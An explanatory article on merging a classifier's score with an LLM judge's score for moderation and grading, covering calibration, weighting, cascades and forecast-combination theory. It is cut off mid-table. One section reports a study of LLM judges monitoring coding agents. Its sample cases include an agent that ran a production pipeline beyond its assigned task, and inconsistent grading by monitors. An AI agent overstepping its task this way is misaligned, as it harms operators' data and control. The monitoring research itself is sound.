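# Combining a classifier's score with an LLM judge's score: fixed weights, learned weights and calibration

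## The screen, the judge and the score that combines them

Many systems that moderate online content or grade the output of AI models score each item twice. First, a classifier (the *screen*), which is a small, fast model trained to recognise one kind of content, scores the item. Then a large language model (the *judge*) reads the same item, usually with a written policy or grading instruction, and returns a verdict or a score. The system combines the two results into one number, often with fixed weights such as 0.7 for the screen and 0.3 for the judge. Methods that combine predictions from several models are called ensemble methods, and this one uses only two models.

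This example uses an invented chat service and invented numbers. The service has 100,000 conversations to check. 2,000 are harmful and 98,000 are not, but nobody at the service knows which. A harmful conversation is a *positive*, and the share of positives, here 2%, is the *base rate*. The screen scores all 100,000 conversations. The judge can read any of them, but each reading takes time and money. The service also has *labels*, which are trusted answers from human reviewers, for a small sample, and it can check both scorers against them.

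Real systems work in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company uses small, fast classifiers that miss few positives for topics such as biology and self-harm, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner then reviews the content they flag. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute, which is a reason to limit its use.

The slower judge model also makes mistakes. OpenAI tested Safety Reasoner and an open-weight relative, gpt-oss-safeguard, by asking for labels under several policies at once and counting an item as correct only if every label was right. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives accuracies of 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 46.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model. The company also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.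 So the screen's score may be worth keeping even after the judge has read the conversation.

### What the two scorers return

A screen usually returns a number between 0 and 1, which isn't necessarily a probability. OpenAI's free moderation model is a typical screen. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists its outputs as an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. In its guide for developers, OpenAI describes each score as the model's confidence that the category is present, and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as the company upgrades the model.

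Other classifiers return *log-odds*, also called a logit, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is a probability. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.02 has −3.89, and 0.98 has +3.89. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. A logit of 6 is equivalent to a probability of about 0.998.

Judges vary more in what they return. The simplest returns yes or no, another gives a grade from 1 to 10, and a third states its confidence as a number. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the judge writes a reason of at most 300 characters and then a probability between 0 and 1, so that the probability follows the reasoning it is supposed to be based on.

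Another way to score a conversation is to use the judge's token probabilities instead of its written answer. Before a language model outputs a token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to every possible one. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, divide the probability of YES by the combined probability of YES and NO. If a model gives YES 0.54 and NO 0.06, the score is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9. The written verdict would be "yes" whether the score was 0.9 or 0.51, so written verdicts alone would split the 100,000 conversations into two groups, with no ranking within either.

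Keeping only the judge's most likely grade loses information in the same way. Suppose a judge puts 60% of its probability on a grade of 7 and 40% on a grade of 9. The most likely grade is 7, but the probability-weighted mean is 7.8. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the mean more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 cases.

Token probabilities can be less informative when a judge reasons in writing before it answers. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes an attempt to detect a judge's uncertainty from the probabilities at its verdict token. This failed because the written reasoning already contained the verdict, and the token only repeated it. In the comparison of grades, judges also did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases when the mean was used as the score. A designer who wants a finely graded score from token probabilities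 may therefore have to give up the written explanation or ask for it afterwards.

The two scores are combined mostly because the next step can use only one number. Say the screen gives one conversation 0.9 and the judge gives it 0.2, while a second conversation gets 0.5 from both. A reviewer can open only one of them first, and an automatic block either happens or does not. Any code that makes these decisions has to contain a rule for combining the scores, even if nobody has written that rule down.

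### The example in numbers

We assume that each scorer in the invented service gives harmless conversations scores that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful conversations follow a bell curve of the same width, with mean 1.5 for the screen and 2.0 for the judge. The distance between the harmless and harmful means, in standard deviations within a class, is the *separation*, written d. Two bell curves of equal width are perhaps the most common model for this kind of analysis, according to *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*. The scores here are positions on a line, not probabilities or logits.

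If the cutoff is 2, each scorer flags every conversation that scores 2 or more. The *true positive rate* is the share of harmful conversations flagged, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless ones flagged. Both scorers have a false positive rate of 2.3%, which is about 2,230 conversations each. The screen's true positive rate is 31%, or 617 conversations, and the judge's is 50%, or 1,000. Most of the flags from either scorer are wrong because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1.

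Any other cutoff would give other rates. To compare scorers without choosing a cutoff, statisticians use the *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff. It has a plain meaning: the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. A coin-flip scorer has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. When both classes follow normal distributions,

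AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 enters because the comparison involves two random scores, one from each class, and the difference between two independent scores with variance 1 has variance 2. For the screen, Φ(1.5/√2) is 0.86. For the judge, Φ(2/√2) is 0.92. If the service drew one harmful and one harmless conversation at random, over and over, the judge would put the pair in the wrong order about 8 times in 100 and the screen about 14 times.

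*Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) derives this relation and tests it on 9,298 heart attack patients, with age as the only predictor of death within 30 days. The measured AUC was 0.759 and the formula gave 0.760. The formula was less accurate in simulations with high AUCs or skewed scores, so it will be only approximate for real classifiers. It holds exactly in the example here because the example was constructed to satisfy it. The paper also notes that the AUC does not depend on the base rate, so the judge's AUC would still be 0.92 if half of all conversations were harmful.

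The gain from combining the scores depends on whether the screen and the judge make errors on the same conversations, so the two separations alone do not determine it.

### Ranking, probability and decision

People want three different things from a combined score, and a score can be good at one and poor at another. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between them, and the distinction also applies outside medicine.

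Ranking is the least demanding use of a score because only the order matters. Suppose the service has reviewers for 5,000 conversations, 5% of the total, and wants to include as many harmful ones as possible. A random 5,000 would contain 100. The screen's top 5,000 contain about 825 and the judge's about 1,190. Gulati and Wunder note that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change the selection. The service could therefore double every score, or take logarithms if all the scores are positive, and still send the same conversations for review.

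AUC is the usual measure of ranking, but a team that knows its review budget should measure performance at that budget. Gulati and Wunder prove that, at a given base rate, AUC amounts to the share of positives found, averaged over all review budgets from 0% to 100%, so an 80% budget counts as much as a 5% one. Their experiments compared a judge with a small classifier that read the judge model's internal activations, both looking for wrong answers to school mathematics problems. For one model, Qwen2.5 7B, the judge had an AUC of 0.873 and the classifier 0.858, a difference within the noise. With a review budget of 5%, though, the classifier found 40% of the errors and the judge 31%.

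A stricter requirement is that the score be a *probability*. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) frames moderation as estimating the probability that content violates a policy. Such a score is *calibrated* if it matches the frequency of harm, so that one in ten conversations scored 0.10 is harmful. Calibrated scores for all 100,000 conversations would add up to about 2,000, which gives the service an estimate of how many are harmful before anyone reviews them.

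Good ranking does not guarantee this. Van Calster and colleagues consider a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, with an AUC of 0.91. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but even women at extreme risk would appear safe. The chat service has a milder version of this problem. A conversation that scores 1.5 on the screen has only a 5.9% probability of being harmful, even though 1.5 is the average score for harmful conversations. Scores near 1.5 are 3.08 times as common among harmful conversations as among harmless ones, but the odds of harm started at 1 to 49, so they rise only to 3.08 to 49.

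The *decision at a threshold* is whether to block or allow a conversation, or whether to escalate it. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the threshold should depend only on how harmful each kind of error is, not on statistical criteria. Their tumour model often runs with a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that removes a cancer. This treats the benefit of the right operation as nine times the harm of an unneeded one. If the chat service considers missing a harmful conversation nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one, it should also flag at 10%. That threshold corresponds to a screen score of 1.88, which flags about 700 harmful and 2,950 harmless conversations, and to a judge score of 1.85, which flags about 1,120 harmful and 3,170 harmless ones.

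Finding those cutoffs required knowing the base rate and both bell curves. A real service starts out knowing neither, so it needs either a calibrated score, on which a 10% probability is 0.10, or enough labels to find the right cutoff on an uncalibrated score.

### A judge for every item, or only for some

Systems with two scorers come in two designs, and only one of them yields two scores for everything. In that design each item goes to both scorers and a formula merges the results. *SafeLLM* (2025), a method for making language models unlearn harmful outputs, contains a clean specimen:

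combined score = α × classifier's probability + (1 − α) × language model's probability, with α between 0 and 1.

The classifier gives the probability that a text is toxic. The language model is asked to choose between "Harmful" and "Harmless", and its score is the probability it gives to "Harmful". The text counts as harmful if the combined score exceeds a threshold. With α at 0.7, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, though their effect depends on the scales of the two scores. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) extends the same design to any number of scorers to detect fabricated answers, and tunes the weights on graded examples.

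The alternative is a *cascade*, in which the screen's score decides whether the judge is called at all. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes one for a video platform with hundreds of millions of uploads a day, where running the large model on everything would cost too much. A light model filters out the low-risk videos and the large one examines the rest. OpenAI's arrangement for biology and self-harm is also a cascade. If the invented service passed on only conversations with a screen score of at least 1, the rest would have no judge's score to combine with the screen's. The judge would read about 16,900 conversations instead of 100,000, and 617 harmful ones would never reach it.

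### Four views on what to do

Practitioners and researchers disagree about how to turn two scores into one decision. Some would put both scores on a common scale and weight them equally or nearly so. Others would use labelled examples to fit a second model that takes the two scores as inputs. A third group would calibrate each score separately, then add the evidence from each in log-odds. A fourth group thinks most items don't need two scores, and that the screen should pick out the few that the judge will decide.

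## Why 0.7 and 0.3 have no fixed meaning

Tools that evaluate or filter language model output often use fixed weights, and the people who choose the weights seldom explain them. Arize's *Composite Evaluator*, a user guide to the company's evaluation software, gives the example score 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × format. A language model grades correctness as 1, 0.5 or 0. Format is 1 if the answer ends with a citation tag and 0 if it doesn't. Arize gives no reason for 0.7 and 0.3, and calls the weights "the only knob" that users have to adjust.

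In *Taming Variability*, Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) have a judge grade short answers to factual questions. They weight correctness at 0.60, faithfulness to the reference answers at 0.20, completeness at 0.15 and clarity at 0.05. They put these weights in the judge's prompt, and the judge itself calculates the total out of 100. They don't explain why clarity should count for 0.05 rather than 0.10.

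Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* lists default weights for four judges, which check the inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results of an AI application. The input judge's weights are 40 for safety from prompt injection (text that tries to override the application's instructions), 35 for safety from jailbreaks and 25 for relevance. The defaults for the other three are 50/30/20, 50/50 and 60/40. Each set must add up to 100, and a judge blocks anything that scores below its threshold, 70 to 75 by default. Cloudera gives no reasons for these numbers either.

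Unlike these examples, CVS Health's software for detecting fabricated answers combines a classifier with a judge. CVS Health's *BS Detector* describes the method, which starts by asking a model the same question several times. A small classifier estimates how far the repeated answers avoid contradicting the original one, and a simple check finds the share that match it exactly. A language model then judges whether the original answer is correct. The company credits the method to a 2023 paper by Chen and Mueller. Its default weights are 0.56 for the classifier, 0.14 for exact matches and 0.30 for the judge, so the two comparisons together get 0.7. Users who list the same three components by name without giving weights get one third for each instead. This more than doubles the weight of the exact-match check, although the user may not have meant to change anything.

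Other designers don't fix the weights. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), a filter for attacks on language models, takes a weighted sum of a classifier's confidence, the similarity to known attacks and a third model's estimate. The weights are *hyperparameters*, meaning settings that someone has to choose.

Suppose the invented chat service copies the familiar numbers, with 0.7 for the screen and 0.3 for the judge.

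### Spread

A ranking depends on how much scores differ between conversations. If the screen gives nearly every conversation the same score, that score has little effect on the order, whatever its weight. A score's influence is therefore its weight multiplied by its standard deviation.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 for the screen's scores, because most conversations score close to 0, and 0.30 for the judge's. The screen's influence is then 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and the judge's is 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.090. The screen has 28% of the total influence and the judge has 72%, roughly the reverse of the weights the service chose. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the combined score has a correlation of 0.93 with the judge's score and 0.36 with the screen's. To give the screen 70% of the influence, the service would need weights of about 0.93 for the screen and 0.07 for the judge.

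The spread of a score affects the ranking, but its average does not. If the judge added 0.1 to every score, the ranking would stay the same and the service would only have to move its threshold.

Keeping both scores between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* rescales every score to that range before combining them, but the scores can still have different spreads. The spread can also depend on the answer format. *UQLM* (2025), which describes the same CVS Health software, offers four formats for a judge: 0 or 1; 0, 0.5 or 1; five evenly spaced grades; or any number from 0 to 1. If a judge's underlying ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its scores is 0.29 when it can return any number and 0.50 when it has to round to 0 or 1. With the same screen and the same weight of 0.3, rounding raises the judge's share of the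 influence from 71% to 81%, even though its underlying ratings haven't changed.

The effective weights also depend on the items being scored. In Arize's example, suppose half the answers are correct. If half the answers also have a citation tag, both scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the influence is 70% to 30%, as written. If 99% of the answers have the tag, the format score hardly varies and the split becomes 92% to 8%. A team that improved its citations would change the effective weights without editing the code.

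### Recalibration

The next problem arises even with two conversations. Conversation A gets 0.99 from the screen and 0.40 from the judge, while conversation B gets 0.60 and 0.90. With weights of 0.7 for the screen and 0.3 for the judge, A's combined score is 0.81 and B's is 0.69, so a reviewer would open A first.

Now the service finds that the screen is overconfident and applies a standard correction, dividing its log-odds by a constant, here 5. A's score of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.60, which becomes 0.92, or a probability of 0.715. B's score falls from 0.60 to 0.520.

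| Conversation | Judge | Screen before | Combined before | Screen after | Combined after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.813 | 0.715 | 0.620 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.690 | 0.520 | 0.634 |

The screen still ranks all 100,000 conversations in the same order, with A above B, but B now has the higher combined score. B's combined score is higher than A's once the divisor exceeds about 4.5.

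The corrected scores may be better, in which case B should have been first all along. But then 0.7 and 0.3 were wrong for the original screen, and the service could not have known this from the weights. Weights are valid only for the version of the screen they were chosen for. OpenAI warns that upgrades to its moderation model may require recalibration. Such an upgrade can change the scores in the same way, even if the service changes nothing.

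### The choice of scale

Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a *linear pool*. The service could instead average log-odds, which can produce a different ranking from the same weights.

The difference is greatest near 0 and 1. Going from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 in probability but 2.3 in log-odds, which is as large a log-odds increase as going from 0.50 to 0.91. Going from 0.500 to 0.509 also adds 0.009 in probability, but less than 0.04 in log-odds.

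In another example, the screen gives conversation C a score of 0.001 and conversation D a score of 0.01, and the judge gives C 0.60 and D 0.55. Averaging the probabilities with weights of 0.7 for the screen and 0.3 for the judge puts C ahead, 0.181 to 0.172, because the judge's scores differ by 0.05 and the screen's by only 0.009. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights and converting back to probabilities puts D ahead, 0.041 to 0.009.

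Which order is better depends on whether the screen's low scores are reliable. If they are calibrated, conversations scored 0.01 are harmful ten times as often as those scored 0.001, and a rule that nearly ignores this difference wastes information. When only 2% of conversations are harmful, most calibrated scores will be in this low range. If the low scores are mostly noise, using log-odds gives that noise more influence. Both rules use the same weights, so the weights don't show which order is better.

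Averaging log-odds doesn't remove the recalibration problem either. Dividing the screen's log-odds by 5 has the same effect as dividing its weight by 5, so the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 effectively become 0.14 and 0.3, and B overtakes A again.

For some judges, a designer has to invent the scale. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, describe a judge for public service chatbots in Singapore. It returns a verdict of safe or attack and a confidence of high, medium or low. The researchers convert these six results to evenly spaced numbers:

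| Verdict | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Attack | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The order of the numbers is sensible, but the words "medium confidence" don't determine whether an attack verdict should score 0.8 or 0.9. The scores are also equally spaced only on the probability scale. In log-odds, the step from 0.4 to 0.6 is 0.81, the step from 0.6 to 0.8 is 0.98, and the step from 0.8 to 1.0 is infinite. Anyone averaging these scores in log-odds would first have to replace the 0 and the 1 with other numbers. The same applies to a judge that answers only yes or no. The words may also be a coarse measure of how sure the judge is.

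### One free number

When the weights must add up to 1, choosing 0.7 for the classifier sets the judge's weight at 0.3. That one choice is enough to set the ranking, because only the ratio between the weights affects the order. Weights of 7 and 3 would produce the same queue for reviewers.

A calibrated probability usually takes three numbers. A common formula is

log-odds of harm = a + b × screen's score + c × judge's score.

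The ratio of b to c corresponds to the weights, but it doesn't determine the sizes of b and c or the value of a. The sizes determine how sharply the probability rises with the scores, and a sets the overall level, which depends heavily on the base rate.

As a result, the level of the combined scores can be badly wrong. Suppose the screen's scores average 0.02, which matches the base rate, while the judge's average 0.20. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined scores average 0.074. Over 100,000 conversations they add up to 7,400, although only 2,000 conversations are harmful. Any positive weight on the judge would make the total too high. A weighted average also can't exceed the higher of the two scores. If both scores are 0.6, the result is 0.6 under any weights, even if agreement between two very different scorers should make harm more likely than either score alone suggests.

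A yes-or-no decision also needs a threshold, and a threshold that works for one scorer may fail for another. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, including an LLM judge, a detector called Jev and two versions of a classifier called Prompt Guard. Jev was better than either version of Prompt Guard at ranking attacks above harmless texts, but at its own cutoff of 0.5 it missed 64.9% of the attacks. Both versions of Prompt Guard missed more than 90% at their default cutoffs. The benchmark was an artificial mixture, and the share of attacks missed depends on which attacks are included, so the defaults may do better elsewhere.

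Choosing new cutoffs would help only up to a point. When the cutoff allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, no method found more than 12.5% of the attacks. A service still has to decide how many false alarms it will accept, because the weights don't determine that.

### The same grade from different judges

The numbers so far were invented, but real judges also differ in how they use a scale. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports a July 2026 test of 16 language models as judges of AI coding agents. The models graded 2,904 *trajectories* (records of an agent's work) from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm).

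Researchers at Apollo, an AI safety organisation, used a language model to insert five kinds of failure into real coding sessions: exposed credentials, ignored instructions, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, and wider safety and security problems. Each judge read the whole trajectory and a written rubric for that kind of failure, but wasn't told what the inserted failure was, where it was or how severe it was meant to be. A separate process, which used several models and stages of review, was given information about the insertion and produced a reference grade. The researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with the reference grade in 99.

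Two of the trajectories show how far the judges could disagree. In one, an agent was supposed only to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran a full production pipeline and made hard-to-reverse changes to production data. In the other, an agent saved a website token to a configuration file and correctly noted that tokens of that type are public by design.

| Judge | Production pipeline | Website token |
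|---|---|---|
| Reference grade | 8 | 2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

A smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano, gave the token an 8. Sonnet 4.6 identified running the pipeline as a violation but gave the harm less weight because the fix was correct and the system was internal. Sonnet 4.6 gave both cases a 2, and GPT-5.5 gave both a 7. If a team sent everything graded 7 or higher to a reviewer, it would send both cases using GPT-5.5's grades and neither using Opus 4.8's.

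Changing the judge would also change the effect of a fixed weight. Suppose a system divides these grades by 10 and gives them a weight of 0.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades for the two cases differ by six points, which moves their combined scores apart by 0.18. Opus 4.8's grades differ by only two points, which moves the combined scores apart by 0.06, a third as much.

Apollo chose these two cases to illustrate the differences, so they don't show how common such large gaps are. Over the whole set, though, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high grades, while the Claude models were more lenient. Adding or subtracting a constant wouldn't always correct this, because a model can grade mild failures too harshly and severe ones too gently. A single judge's average error could also differ by as much as 0.9 of a grade between kinds of failure.

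Apollo measured how well judges ranked trajectories and how close their scores were to the reference grades, and a different judge did best on each measure. Opus 4.8 ranked them best, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference grades. GPT-5.5's scores were closest to the grades, with an average error of 0.90 of a grade. A team that needs the 50 worst trajectories might choose Opus 4.8, while a team that reviews everything scored above 8 might choose GPT-5.5.

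The reference grades also came from language models, so the study can't establish which judge is right. It is still evidence that the judges disagree, because a 2 from one and a 7 from another are five grades apart whatever the true severity is. The failures were artificial, and judges might agree more or less on natural ones.

The study also provides evidence for simple averages. The plain mean of GPT-5.5's and Opus 4.8's scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 and an average error of 0.85, slightly better than the best single judge on each measure. Apollo selected the best combinations on the same data it used to evaluate them, so the true gains may be smaller. Averaging helps because one model's bias can partly cancel another's, but it helps less when the models share their errors. The correlation between errors reached 0.78 among the Claude models and was 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.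 All of these judges used the same scale and rubrics, whereas a screen and a judge usually share neither.

### Weights as a statement of values

A fixed weight is not arbitrary when it reflects how much a team cares about different qualities of an answer, such as correctness and a citation tag. Under Arize's weights, a correct answer without a tag scores 0.70, a partly correct answer with a tag scores 0.65 and a wrong answer with a tag scores 0.30. A team can decide whether it agrees with that order. If it considers an answer without a citation nearly worthless, it can raise the weight for format, and no experiment could prove that preference wrong.

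Even these value weights need a fixed scale. Arize's 0.7 has a meaning because the guide defines 1 as a correct answer and 0 as an incorrect one. Pang and colleagues include three examples in their prompt, scored 15, 90 and 95, to make the judge less likely to bunch its scores together. If the correctness scores barely varied, a weight of 0.60 on them would have little effect on the ranking.

Value weights can also permit trade-offs that nobody intended. If Cloudera's input judge takes a weighted average of its criteria, a message that gets only 30 out of 100 for safety from prompt injection, and full marks for everything else, scores 12 + 35 + 25 = 72 and passes a threshold of 70. A team that finds this unacceptable could choose other weights or set a separate minimum for each criterion.

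The chat service's case is different because its screen and judge both estimate whether the same conversation is harmful. Their weights are *evidence weights*. How much to rely on each scorer depends on how well it separates harmful conversations from harmless ones, what scale it uses and how often the two make the same mistakes. The service can check these facts against labels. If it finds more harmful conversations within the review budget with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 than with 0.7 and 0.3, the first pair is better for that purpose, regardless of anyone's preference. Arize also separates the two cases and has another guide for combining several models' verdicts on the same question.

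When both scores are evidence, value judgements still matter, but they belong in the threshold, as in the tumour example. Greater concern about missed harm is a reason to change the threshold, not to move weight from the screen to the judge.

Suppose the classifier looks for toxic language while the LLM judge applies a broader policy. If the service only wants to find policy violations, toxic language is evidence of a violation, and the service can use labeled examples to estimate how much weight that evidence should get. If the service also objects to toxic language that the policy allows, it has two aims, and part of the weighting depends on how much it cares about each, which it can't learn from labels.

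## The case for simple weights

In research in psychology and economics, equal weights often come close to the best possible weights, and they sometimes beat weights calculated from data. This is a reason not to collect labels to calculate the weights, even though labels can show which weights work best. But the argument depends on conditions that a system adding a classifier's score to a judge's grade can easily fail to meet.

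### Crude weights in psychology

A *proper* linear model is a weighted sum whose weights are fitted to past data, usually by regression. An *improper* one sets its weights by a cruder method, such as using intuition, choosing them at random or making them all equal. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked how much accuracy is lost by using these cruder weights.

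Most of his evidence comes from three groups of people. For the largest, 861 psychiatric patients, the task was to use 11 scores from a personality test to predict whether each patient would later be diagnosed with neurosis or psychosis. The second task was to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students from 10 measures, including aptitude tests and peer ratings. The third was to use an entrance exam, college grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how the faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 of its students. The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the real outcome. The regression figures are for people whose data wasn't used to set the weights.

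| Task | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (861 patients, 11 scores) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (90 students, 10 measures) | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings (111 students, 3 measures) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than regression on the two smaller groups and clearly worse on the largest. In Dawes's table, equal weights did better three times, but two of those results come from the same 90 students, whose grades two groups of judges tried to predict.

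Sample size probably explains much of the pattern. There were 78 patients for each test score, but only 9 students for each measure used to predict grades. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression may need 15 to 20 people per predictor before its weights do better than equal ones. For the faculty ratings, the half of the sample used to fit the weights had about 18 students per measure, which is within that range.

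Dawes and a colleague also tested random weights. For each task they generated 10,000 sets of weights, choosing the sizes at random but giving each measure the sign they expected it to have. On average these models did at least as well as the human judges, so much of the predictive power must have come from picking relevant measures and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

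One of Dawes's examples has two inputs, as the chat service does. He predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love, which gives the inputs weights of −1 and 1 without fitting them to data. Among 27 people at Oregon, the difference had a correlation of 0.40 with their own happiness ratings, although neither input was a statistically significant predictor by itself.

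Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, had already offered a mathematical reason for such results. His argument is a proof and uses no data. He assumed uncorrelated predictors, all scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, with true regression weights anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and asked what happens if someone uses 0.5 for all of them. The loss on each predictor is the square of the error in its weight. An error of 0.1 therefore costs 1% of the variance in the outcome, and an error of 0.2 costs 4%. Averaged over the whole range the loss is 1/48 per predictor, or about 4% of the variance for two predictors. (Wainer prints 1/96, but his integral leaves out the density of the uniform distribution, which is 2.)

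That is the loss when someone knows the true weights and ignores them. Wainer expected equal weights to compare even better with estimated ones, because regression fits some of the noise in its sample and a few unusual cases can distort it, while equal weights avoid both problems. Einhorn and Hogarth, whose 1975 work he built on, were more cautious and didn't support equal weights once a large sample could show that the true weights differ.

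Dawes's data on 861 patients support the cautious view. Equal weights explained about 12% of the variance in diagnosis, and regression explained about 21%. This doesn't contradict Wainer's theorem, because the data can't meet its assumptions. The theorem assumes uncorrelated predictors with weights of at least 0.25, and 11 such predictors would explain at least 69% of the variance. But the result shows that real data can fall outside those assumptions, and that the loss from equal weights can then be large.

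### Why calculated weights can lose

Economists faced the same problem when they combined forecasts. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, with weights based on each set's past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

Suppose two forecasts are right on average. Their errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and a correlation of ρ. If the first forecast has a weight of w and the second 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

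w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

As w changes, this traces a U-shaped curve. Its slope is zero at the lowest point, which gives the best weight:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

If the errors are uncorrelated, this reduces to σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²), so the more accurate forecast gets more weight. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, w* is ½ whatever the correlation, unless their errors are identical, in which case the weights make no difference.

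If two forecasts have uncorrelated errors with variances of 4 and 6, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which reduce the variance to 2.4. Equal weights give a variance of 2.5, which is 4% higher but still well below the variance of 4 from using the more accurate forecast alone.

In practice, a forecaster has to estimate the true variances from past errors. Using a weight w other than w* increases the variance of the combined forecast's error by (w − w*)² times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, which is 10 in this example. Equal weights are off by 0.1, so they add 0.1² × 10 = 0.1. The error in an estimated weight depends on the sample, and if it is also typically 0.1, estimating the weight is no better on average than using equal weights. By a standard large-sample approximation, the average increase from estimating one weight is the best variance divided by the number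 of past forecasts. Here that is 2.4 divided by the number, so a forecaster with fewer than about 24 past forecasts would do better with equal weights.

Forecasters had noticed for decades that simple averages kept beating supposedly optimal weights, which they called the *forecast combination puzzle*. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed it to error in estimating the weights. They also supported the popular compromise of estimating each forecast's accuracy but ignoring the correlation between the forecasts' errors, which leaves fewer estimates that could be wrong.

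Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) worked out the theory more fully in *The forecast combination puzzle* and tested it in a simulation. They used 30 observations to estimate the weights and repeated each case a million times. The table shows the error variance of the combined forecast in four of their cases. The ratio in the left column follows from the simulation's settings.

| Larger error variance ÷ smaller | Equal weights | Estimated, ignoring correlation | Estimated, with correlation |
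|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 1.3 | 1.46 | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| 1.6 | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 2.3 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

When the forecasts were equally accurate, estimating the weights in full raised the variance by 3 to 4% compared with equal weights. When one forecast had 2.3 times the error variance of the other, full estimation cut the variance by about 15%. The two methods broke even at a ratio of about 1.3, but this isn't a general rule because the correlation between the errors also changes from row to row. Estimating the weights while ignoring the correlation was a good compromise, almost as good as equal weights in the top row and almost as good as full estimation in the bottom row.

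In one well-known example of the puzzle, Smith and Wallis concluded that the simple average did win, but by a margin of no practical importance. Researchers still compare equal and optimal weights. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) uses them as its two benchmarks for forecasting stock market returns, and repeats the warning about estimating weights from limited data.

The argument from estimation error applies only weakly to the chat service, because the service needs to estimate just one ratio rather than the up to 11 weights in Dawes's regression. With a few hundred suitable labels, it could probably estimate that ratio well enough to avoid most of the loss from estimation error.

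### How flat the optimum is

Another argument for simple weights holds no matter how many labels the service has. Performance changes so little near the best weights that finding them exactly gains almost nothing.

In the invented service, the separation is 1.5 for the screen and 2.0 for the judge. If the screen has weight a and the judge has weight b, the combined score averages 0 for harmless conversations and 1.5a + 2.0b for harmful ones. Both scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, so the combined score has a standard deviation of √(a² + b² + 2abr). Here r is the *within-class correlation*, meaning the correlation of the two scores among conversations that share the same label. The combined separation is therefore:

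d = (1.5a + 2.0b) / √(a² + b² + 2abr).

Suppose r is 0, so that among harmless conversations, a high score from the screen doesn't make a high score from the judge any more likely. This is a generous assumption. The best weights are then proportional to the two separations, 1.5 and 2.0, or about 0.43 for the screen and 0.57 for the judge. The last column of the table shows how many harmful conversations reviewers would find by reading the 5,000 highest-scoring conversations.

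| Screen / judge | Separation | AUC | Harmful found in top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 / 0.57 (best) | 2.50 | 0.961 | about 1,510 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 2.47 | 0.960 | about 1,500 |
| 0.30 / 0.70 | 2.43 | 0.957 | about 1,470 |
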